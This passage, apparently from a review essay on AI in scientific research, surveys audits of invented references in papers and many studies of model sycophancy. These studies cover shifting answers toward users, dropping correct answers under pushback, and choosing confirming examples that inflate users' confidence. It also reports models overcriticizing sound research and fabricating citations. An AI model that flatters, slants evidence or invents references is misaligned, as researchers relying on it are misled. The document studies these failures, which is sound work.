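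In the other audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. The references came from papers in the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles. Some real references fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline and attributed only the excess to hallucination.

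By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

The two audits give very different rates for biomedical papers. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample averaged 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 57 per 10,000 in early 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team could detect. Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed identifier, so it would have missed any invented reference without one. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how often its detections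 were correct, but not how many invented references it missed. Zhao and colleagues' method could instead overcount, since any other change that made real references harder to match after 2022 would raise their estimate.

Neither audit shows that a language model produced any particular reference, and the *Lancet* letter also mentions paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. But the timing and distribution suggest that models are a major cause. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in fields where the writing showed more signs of AI use (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs.

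Invented references have also appeared in conference papers. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, identified references to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Of those papers, 49 contained only one or two. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, up from three the year before.

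Automatic checkers can greatly overstate the number of invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references but could confirm only 30 as invented. Badalova and Mayr tried five checking programs on 104 references, of which 33 had a serious problem. The most sensitive program caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones.

The invented references list the kind of authors one would expect from a system that fills in likely names. When Zhao and colleagues could match the listed authors to real people, those people had published 68.8% more papers than authors listed on comparable real references. The real references in affected papers also tended to have prominent authors. If a model suggested those too, its influence on which work gets cited would extend well beyond the invented references.

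Review articles are especially prone to invented references, perhaps because they have long reference lists and researchers often use AI for the summarizing they require. Topaz reported 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 for other papers. When his team did its audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

Screening catches only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. A growing number now have entries in Google Scholar because published papers cite them. A person or tool that looks up an invented reference may therefore find a record of an article that doesn't exist.

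## Sycophancy: answers and summaries that lean toward the user's view

Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward the user's beliefs or wishes without evidence to justify the shift. Researchers often hint at the answer they hope for by mentioning their hypothesis when they ask a model about a paper. Most of the tests of summaries and literature reviews described so far used requests without such hints.

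### Politeness, tailoring and updating

A researcher who asks a model about the invented trial of evening lamps for insomnia may hope that the lamps work. The answer is sycophantic if the model doesn't mention that a third of the participants stopped using the lamp, but would mention it to someone who doubted the lamps. If the model praises the researcher's question and still reports the dropouts, it is only being polite. If it skips explaining a confidence interval because the researcher is a statistician, it is fitting the answer to the reader. If the researcher mentions that the journal has corrected the results, the model should change its answer, since the correction is evidence.

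Tone and content are hard to separate in practice. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, cite research in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. Personalization can make a model more or less independent of the user's views, depending on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* reports that personalized models challenged the user's assumptions more when acting as advisers, but abandoned their own positions significantly more often when acting as social peers.

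Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. Most counted leaning toward a user's position as sycophantic, even if the model did it only through selective framing. They were divided over whether softening feedback and avoiding criticism also counted.

Proper updating is the hardest of these related behaviors to separate from sycophancy, because a user's opinion can itself be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by attributing the same belief to different people. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome X given some evidence E, using prompts that mention nobody's opinion, attribute a prediction of X to an unnamed third person, or attribute it to the user. Suppose the model's answers are 75%, 80% and 92%, respectively. The first five-point increase could be a reasonable response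 to learning that somebody expects X. The other 12 points appear only when that person is the user, and Atwell and colleagues count them as sycophancy.

They also check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. By Bayes' rule, the probability of X after seeing E should be

P(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

One task is to forecast how a conversation will end. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of success, and assigns a friendly remark a probability of 60% in negotiations that succeed and 20% in those that fail. After such a remark, its estimate of success should rise to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. Checking the model's estimate against this calculation doesn't require knowing the outcome, so the method also works for questions whose answers nobody knows.

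Atwell and colleagues found sycophantic shifts across several models and three tasks, two of which were judging whether an action is moral and whether a culture would accept it. The effect on accuracy depended on how the model responded to evidence in general. Most models that already overreacted to evidence made significantly larger errors when the user stated a view. A model that underreacts can end up closer to the right probability if the user happens to push it in the right direction.

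The comparison with a third person may overstate sycophancy. A researcher who asks about a trial may have run it, and a model could be right to give that researcher's opinion more weight than a stranger's. The comparison may also understate sycophancy because, as Atwell and colleagues note, mentioning only one outside opinion may suggest that the user shares it. Some sycophancy could then already be present in the comparison condition.

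### The same paper for different readers

Calvin Isch and Grace Jennings studied this problem in research summaries for their ACL 2026 paper, "Narrative License and Model Sycophancy in LLM Summaries of Scientific Work". They use "narrative license" to mean describing a study in language more certain, general or dramatic than the evidence supports. Their laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania reports that summaries can shift with the user's beliefs, so two people may get different descriptions of the same paper. Nee and colleagues cite the work as controlled evidence that narrative framing can cause sycophantic distortions of research findings.

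The finding shows that models can do this, not that they usually do, but it matters for research because a summary can lean toward the user's view without containing a false statement. A believer in light therapy might read that participants with the bright lamp fell asleep sooner and that 58% reported better sleep. A doubter might read that the trial lasted only eight weeks and that a third of the participants stopped using the lamp. Someone who checked each sentence of either summary against the article would find no errors.

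Most sycophancy studies would not detect this kind of lean. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that overtly contradict a correct answer in favor of a user's error. Only 16 covered framing, hedging, selective evidence or omissions that favor the user's side of a contestable question. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) similarly distinguishes factual from tonal sycophancy in statistical analysis. Reporting a p-value of 0.04 as 0.01 to please the user is factual sycophancy, while reporting it correctly but calling it "striking confirmation" is tonal.

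### Where the lean comes from

The standard explanation for sycophancy dates from 2023, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the human judgments that developers use in preference training. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic response over a correct one. A model trained to win their approval would learn to agree with them. In support of this explanation, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that preference data sets reward social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. In tests with moral conflicts, models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. Cheng et al. (2026) observe in *Science* that developers also have a commercial incentive to keep sycophantic answers, since users prefer them and they drive engagement.

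However, some early studies found sycophancy in models with no preference training, while others found almost none. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain much of this disagreement in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the pretrained model through each available stage of later training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

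Earlier studies had mostly counted changed answers, which mixes up how strongly a suggestion moved the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately:

gap = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.70 and B a probability of 0.10. The gap between them, measured as the natural log of their ratio, is 1.95. After the user suggests B, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.30. The suggestion has narrowed the gap by 1.44, to 0.51, but the model's answer stays the same. A second model that started at 0.40 and 0.30 had a gap of 0.29, so the same push would make it switch to B. A count of changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both equally.

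Measured this way, every pretrained model deferred to a claim in the prompt. These models also ranked sources in the same order as their post-trained versions, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable person's. This makes sense for a system that learned to predict documents, because when an expert in a text gives an answer, the rest of the text often agrees with it.

The tendency to back down in conversation had a different origin. After a model had answered, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from, regardless of its initial confidence in them. Some of these versions had been through instruction tuning but not yet preference training, so raters' preference for agreement can't be the whole cause.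 Preference training can still add to it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) compared the training stages of four open models. In one of them, the increase in agreement caused by a user's stated preference rose from 19 to 42 percentage points during preference training.

An objection given without a reason is weak evidence, so it should change low-confidence answers more often than high-confidence ones. But when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested changed both about equally often. These models were complying with the user rather than weighing the objection against their confidence in the original answer.

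### When a model should give way

A model that never changed its answer would have no sycophancy, but it would also ignore a researcher who was right. Nee and colleagues measure the balance with a score for selective updating, which they adopt from a benchmark called SycoBench-600:

S = U − F

U is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when the user suggests the right one. F is the share of right answers that it gives up when the user suggests a wrong one. They used existing records to compute the score for the seven models whose votes they had also studied, and ran three small open models themselves. The table gives the results in percent, with S in percentage points. The "under pressure" column shows the share of all questions that the model answered correctly at first and again in three separate follow-ups, in which the user expressed doubt, cited an authority or suggested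 a wrong answer.

| Model | Right at first | Right under pressure | F | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 | 79.9 | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9 | 57.4 | 19.4 | 82.2 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3 | 81.7 | 4.7 | 59.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9 | 28.5 | 47.6 | 99.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 70.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.7 | 58.1 | 9.9 | 43.4 | 33.5 |
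| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1 | 29.8 | 3.9 | 31.6 | 27.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 17.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 13.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 65.1 | 16.2 | 49.9 | 35.8 | −14.1 |

SmolLM3 accepted every suggestion, right or wrong, so its score is 0. A model that rejected every suggestion would also score 0. Suppose a researcher suggests an answer to every question and is right 60% of the time. SmolLM3's accuracy would fall from 68.5% to 60%, because a model that accepts every suggestion is exactly as accurate as its user. A model that rejected every suggestion would not benefit from the researcher's knowledge, so its accuracy would stay the same. If the researcher's errors were unrelated to the model's, GPT-4o would rise from 83% to about 89%, which is better than either the model or the researcher could do alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku would rise only from 73% to 75%, because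 it would lose nearly as many right answers as it gained.

Gemma3 gave up right answers more readily than it corrected wrong ones. It failed 36.5 percentage points more often when told that an expert or a textbook disagreed than when faced with simple doubt. For Qwen3, the two kinds of pressure had nearly the same effect.

GPT-4o-mini, which Nee and colleagues call resistant, lost only 3.9% of its right answers when the user suggested a wrong one. But it answered 79.1% of the questions correctly at first and stayed right under all three kinds of pressure on only 29.8%. It must therefore have lost more than half of its initially right answers when the user expressed doubt or cited an authority without naming an alternative. Testing this model with only one kind of pushback would have been misleading.

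The published records cover older models, and the scores of the most accurate models are based on few errors. Gemini's value for U comes from 78 wrong answers, and the 95% interval for its score runs from 39.7 to 69.0. The suggestions also came without reasons, so a model could tell good ones from bad ones only by reconsidering the question. A researcher who corrects a model, by contrast, can usually point to a passage or a calculation.

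### Skeptical users and settled science

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether sycophancy leads three small open models to retreat from established science when the user doubts it. The study analyzed 135,000 responses to questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from a user who was neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical. None of the models moved toward presenting the consensus and its rejection as equally credible. On climate change, strong skepticism nearly tripled the rate of phrases asserting the consensus in Llama's answers. Qwen's answers also became more assertive, though softer in tone, and Mistral's hardly changed.

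Llama was an exception. Its rebuttals became weaker when a skeptical user repeated myths about vaccines. Over five rounds of mounting skepticism about climate change, its statements of fact also weakened, although its corrections of myths became stronger. Mistral seems to have held steady because its activations barely reflected the user's skepticism. Probes of the models' activations perfectly distinguished neutral from skeptical prompts in Llama and Qwen, but were only 72% accurate in Mistral.

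These results count against the idea that models simply echo whoever is asking. They are less informative about most research questions, because the training text repeats the correct view on climate change and evolution many times. On a disputed treatment, a model's tendency to repeat the common view would do little to counter the influence of a user's opinion. Llama's increased assertiveness doesn't quite track the truth either, because a user's doubt is not evidence for global warming. A model that tracked the evidence would explain itself more fully but would not become more certain.

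### Asking instead of stating

Users can change how far a model leans toward their view by rephrasing their request. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into ten statements that asserted or denied the same claim with varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two other language models graded the responses for sycophancy.

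AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of a study on sycophancy, reports that responses to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy rose with the user's certainty, from a plain statement to "I believe" to "I am convinced". It was also higher when the prompt used "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then had a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting. Researchers can also rephrase their own statements, asking "What does this trial show about light therapy?" instead of writing "I'm convinced that light therapy works, and this trial seems to confirm it."

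The experiment used single messages on matters with no clear correct answer, so it didn't test summaries of papers. The choice of grader also affected the scores much more than the topic did. Parikh avoided graders by asking 106 models for yes-or-no answers about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, and the average increase was 24 points. This supports AISI's main advice.

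But Parikh's results complicate the finding about certainty. Models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 points more often than with "Luna is the better choice, right?" Part of the gap may arise because the first version can be read as the weaker claim that Luna might be better. Newer models also tend to resist questions ending in "right?". Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with this wording than with a neutral question, but 14 points more often when the sentence ended in "maybe?". Parikh concludes that such models respond to how the sentence is constructed, not to what it reveals about the user's preference. If developers have trained models to resist certain phrases, a test that uses those phrases will make the problem look solved.

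### Why the benchmarks disagree

Sycophancy benchmarks can rank the same model very differently. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which tests whether models give in to rebuttals of factual answers, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it tested, while ELEPHANT, which looks at personal advice, ranked it the least. OpenAI reported that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but ELEPHANT still found the model substantially sycophantic. These results are compatible because a model can defend its arithmetic and still tell users that they behaved well in a quarrel.

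The measured effect also depends on the neutral question a benchmark uses for comparison. Parikh found that adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", by 1.4 points when that question also named the alternative, and by 17.0 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" The same models could therefore look almost unaffected by "right?" or strongly resistant to it.

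Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and object that none of this research evaluates whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Such evaluations would be useful for studying flattery but would help less with slanted summaries, because a reader may never notice the slant.

A single sycophancy score is therefore of little use to researchers unless the test resembles their intended task. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) came closer to a research task than most by testing whether models would approve bad research methods. They wrote ten excerpts from clinical research, each with one major flaw, and ten matching versions without it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed them under three stated levels of user expertise and seven framings of the prompt, some of which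 expressed confidence or invoked authority.

The models called a flawed excerpt sound in only 3 of 2,100 reviews. Users who claimed expertise got no more false reassurance than those who did not. This agrees with *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), which found that a user's opinion changed models' answers but stated expertise had a negligible effect.

The models' usual error was to criticize sound work. Anthropic's models recommended major revision for 14.5% of the corrected excerpts and OpenAI's for 48.8%, and the companies' consumer products had substantially higher rates. When the prompt expressed high confidence, the odds of such a recommendation were 2.74 times as high as with neutral wording (95% interval 1.05 to 7.14), though the overall effect of the framing was not statistically significant. If a fifth of the studies in a collection had a major flaw, and the models flagged all of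 those plus 14.5% or 48.8% of the sound ones, about 63% of the flags from Anthropic's models would be correct, compared with 34% of those from OpenAI's.

The models almost never gave false reassurance, which is good news, but this is partly a result of the task. A request for a structured review invites criticism, whereas a comment like "I think this paper proves my point" does not. The definition of false reassurance was also lenient, because a review that missed the planted flaw but objected to something harmless would not have counted. A model that objected to every study would therefore never have given false reassurance, just as a model that accepts every correction never rejects a valid one.

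## What an agreeable assistant does to a researcher's beliefs

Suppose a researcher who thinks bright evening lamps help people with insomnia asks an assistant for relevant trials. The assistant lists five that found a benefit, all real and correctly described. If 20 trials exist and half found a benefit, five picked at random would all be favorable only 1.6% of the time, so the list looks like strong evidence that most trials are favorable. But if the assistant picked these five because they fit the researcher's view, they show only that at least five favorable trials exist.

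Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that examples chosen to fit a user's hypothesis raise the user's confidence in it without bringing the user any nearer the truth. This happens even if every example is true and the user reasons perfectly from it, because the user wrongly assumes that the examples are a fair sample.

### One example with numbers

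Batista and Griffiths based their test on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. As *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes it, Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six people got it right on their first announced answer. People tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by 2, and then propose triples like 8-10-12 that fit both their guess and the real rule. Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot supply the triples.

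Suppose a user is considering only two rules for triples of numbers from 2 to 20. The narrow rule, "even numbers rising by 2", allows 8 triples, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The broad rule, "any even numbers", allows 1,000, because there are 10 choices for each position. If the chatbot picks at random from the triples that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 has a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. Seeing it should multiply the odds of the narrow rule by 125. A user who thought the two rules equally likely would then be 99.2% confident of the narrow one.

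That calculation is wrong if the chatbot always picks a triple that fits the user's guess. It would then be equally likely to show 8-10-12 under either rule, so the odds shouldn't change. A random triple would have been far more useful, because if the broad rule is true, 992 of the 1,000 possible triples rule out the narrow one.

### The general argument

Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h before seeing a new example d. An honest chatbot draws its examples from the true process, whatever the user has guessed. After n examples, the user's belief in h is proportional to

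p(h) × p(d₁|h) × p(d₂|h) × … × p(dₙ|h)

As the number of examples grows, the user becomes increasingly confident in the hypothesis that best predicts them. If the true hypothesis is among those the user is considering, the user will find it.

An agreeable chatbot waits for the user to state a hypothesis, h*, and then draws an example from p(d|h*). The user doesn't know this and updates as before:

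p(h|d) = p(d|h)p(h)/m(d), where m(d) = Σ p(d|h′)p(h′), summed over every hypothesis h′

Batista and Griffiths assume that users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so that someone who is 70% confident of a rule states it 70% of the time. In that case m(d) is also how often the agreeable chatbot produces the example d. To find the user's average belief after one example, we weight each possible result by m(d), which cancels:

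average of p(h|d) = Σ m(d) × p(d|h)p(h)/m(d) = p(h) × Σ p(d|h) = p(h)

Both sums run over all possible examples, and the second equals 1, so the average belief is exactly what it was before the conversation. The true rule doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation.

Individual users nevertheless become very confident. Imagine 1,000 people who each think the two number rules equally likely. Half of them state the narrow rule, see a triple that fits it and become 99.2% confident of it. The other 500 state the broad rule and see a random even triple. About four of them happen to see a triple that rises by 2 and also become 99.2% confident of the narrow rule, while the other 496 conclude that it is false. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%, but if the broad rule is true, 504 people are now almost certain of the wrong rule, compared with about eight if the chatbot had been honest.

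A user who knew exactly how the chatbot chose its examples would not be misled by them, but the effect on a user who only suspects that the chatbot is agreeable is less clear. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this with a question that has two possible answers. In each of 100 rounds, the chatbot had two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the right answer. An agreeable chatbot limited to true facts reported one that supported the user's stated opinion whenever it could. If the user stated the wrong answer, the chatbot would have a fact to support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who took the reported facts for a random selection would expect 60% of them to support that answer if it were correct and 40% if it were wrong. Because 64% is closer to 60%, the facts would seem to confirm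 the user's mistake.

In these simulations, agreeable chatbots left more users at least 99% confident of the wrong answer, even when only one reply in ten was agreeable. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. True but selectively presented facts misled warned users more often than invented facts did. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection is harder to detect statistically.

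Both arguments are about ideal reasoners, so scientific training alone does not protect against the problem. But researchers have other sources of evidence, which the simulated users lacked. A researcher who already knows of three failed lamp trials will notice that they are missing from the list.

### The experiment

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and assigned each to one of five versions of a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone started with the triple 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and the chatbot gave them a new triple between rounds. The table shows the results for four of the versions.

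| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (unmodified chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth version, which was instructed to praise participants' thinking but not told how to choose triples, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. Praise alone therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the discovery rate.

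The clearest result is the difference between random triples and the unmodified chatbot, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The evidence that contradicting people helps them find the rule is much weaker. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming versions (p = 0.143), and the unmodified chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming version only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The effect on confidence was much larger. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming version and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

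Dropout was uneven, with 16.1% of the final confidence ratings missing in the random condition and 1.8% in the confirming condition. People may have given up when the random triples kept refuting their guesses. The uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if 16.1% of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

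The experiment doesn't show why the unmodified chatbot behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have learned from human ratings to agree with users, or may have interpreted the request as asking for verification. They also suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations may favor examples consistent with what the user has said. If that is the cause, ordinary next-token prediction could mislead a user without any flattery.

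The task took a median of 5.4 minutes and didn't involve anything the participants cared about. They also couldn't propose triples of their own, whereas a researcher can run another analysis or read a paper that the assistant didn't mention. But people don't always use this freedom well, as Wason's participants showed. Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977), in *Psychology of the scientist*, compared how 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 Protestant ministers tested hypotheses. The scientists reasoned no better than the ministers and ran fewer experiments per hypothesis. The study is old and small, but it doesn't support the idea that a doctorate stops people from habitually looking for confirmation.

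### Slanted questions and ordinary search

Users who ask a one-sided question can get one-sided evidence even without an agreeable assistant. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. Participants were somewhat more likely to search for caffeine's benefits if they thought it was healthy, and for its risks if they thought it was harmful. Across the topics, the correlations between beliefs and search terms ranged from 0.13 to 0.34.

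To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterward differed in the direction of the phrases they had searched. Answers from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had a similar effect. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

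Only 5% to 11% of participants said they had chosen their search terms to confirm what they believed, and the effect remained when the researchers excluded them. A second search didn't weaken the link between people's earlier and later beliefs, though only 130 people took part in that study. The gap in beliefs about caffeine roughly halved, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, when researchers asked people before they searched to consider what the opposite phrase would find. People also updated their beliefs more when they saw broader results, which they rated as no less useful or relevant than narrow ones.

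Leung and Urminsky expect the effect when people's beliefs shape their search terms, the results depend on the direction of those terms, and people are willing to change their minds. These conditions probably hold for a researcher new to a field. They are less likely to hold for a specialist with firm views, or for a systematic review that uses neutral search terms chosen in advance. An assistant can add to the problem because it may respond to the opinion behind a slanted question as well as to the question itself.

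### Agreeable advice that still helped

The largest experiment on this subject suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, including dividing money, forecasting earnings and working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision, in some tasks after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes and in others without one.

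The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot, with a gap of 0.81 rather than about 1.03. They would have moved further apart if they had simply followed it. Accuracy also improved by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

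This is compatible with the results of Batista and Griffiths, who compared agreeable examples with random ones, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable conversation with none at all. Also, 38% of the considerations raised by Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot went against the user's leaning, whereas a triple that fits the user's guess contains nothing against it. When they told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of considerations that supported the user's leaning rose to 77% and the benefit nearly disappeared, although people still did not move significantly further apart than without a chatbot.

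Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and so discount the chatbots' answers. The views of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of less frequent users, which supports this idea. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that such discounting has limits, particularly when every statement the chatbot makes is true.

The result gives researchers a good reason not to assume that every agreeable answer leaves them worse off. Some of the tasks required judging evidence, so they are more relevant to research than advice about relationships. But nobody in the experiment had spent years defending a hypothesis, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement could have stronger effects where people's identities are involved.

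### Trust in agreeable models

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people trusted agreeable models more than critical ones, which may give them less reason to look for a critical one (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). Their experiments, with 2,405 people, concerned personal conflicts, not research. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. Those who got endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

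Across the experiments, participants rated agreeable responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the agreeable models 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to them. They often described these models as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

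The study compared it with a disapproving model and had no neutral version, so part of the difference may reflect dislike of criticism. Such dislike could also explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found their extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar dislike of bluntness in everyday tasks. Users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 for respect on average and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47, but how often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions.

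A researcher may like hearing that a hypothesis is strong, but has more reason to want criticism than someone describing a quarrel, because referees will look for weaknesses in the work. The findings on trust may therefore partly apply to researchers. The findings on apologies have no obvious equivalent in research.

### Evidence from scientists

None of these experiments measured what an agreeable assistant does to scientists' beliefs about their own research, but studies of experts provide some indirect evidence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with more expertise in investing moved less toward an AI's financial advice than novices did, although they rated it higher on moral trust. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists worked with an AI assistant on a scientific assessment. Afterward, 62% reported having seen sycophancy, and none fully trusted the assistant.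 These scientists did more than read its drafts, since they added most of the final report's content themselves. But people who notice sycophancy in a draft may still miss which studies it left out. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) points out that early-career researchers may be more exposed, because they are still learning what they need to know to recognize an inadequate answer.

In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 26 models proposed hypotheses based on puzzles from scientists' own preprints, and 5,259 of those scientists provided usable ratings. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. This preference need not be bias, since they also considered such hypotheses more feasible and more likely to be true, and they may have been right.

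The models rarely produced the hypothesis that an expected effect would be absent. Scientists had proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. Models that had only been pretrained were not consistently better, so training on human approval is probably not the whole cause. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from a literature in which scientists seldom publish findings of no effect. A researcher who asks such a model what might explain poor sleep in older adults could therefore get several plausible causes to test, but probably not the hypothesis that one of them makes no difference.

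## Which checks make a model usable for which research task

A researcher can safely use a model that makes mistakes if there is an easy, reliable way to catch them. The table lists common research tasks, starting with those that have the strongest checks.

| Task | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof written in Lean | A program verifies every step | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
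| Code | Tests | Inputs that nobody tested, and whether the analysis suits the question |
| Calculation | Comparison with a known answer | New cases, which have no known answer |
| Quotation | Searching the source for the words | Whether the words support the claim |
| Cited claim | Reading the source | Whether the source is sound, and what other sources found |
| Importance, novelty, weight of evidence | Expert judgment | Whether the expert is right |

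For the tasks in the first rows, software can run the check and return errors to the model to fix, so the two together have what Reynolds calls corrective control. The check in the last row depends entirely on the researcher.

### Proofs and code

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial progress on 372 open mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported full solutions to 63% of the 372. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

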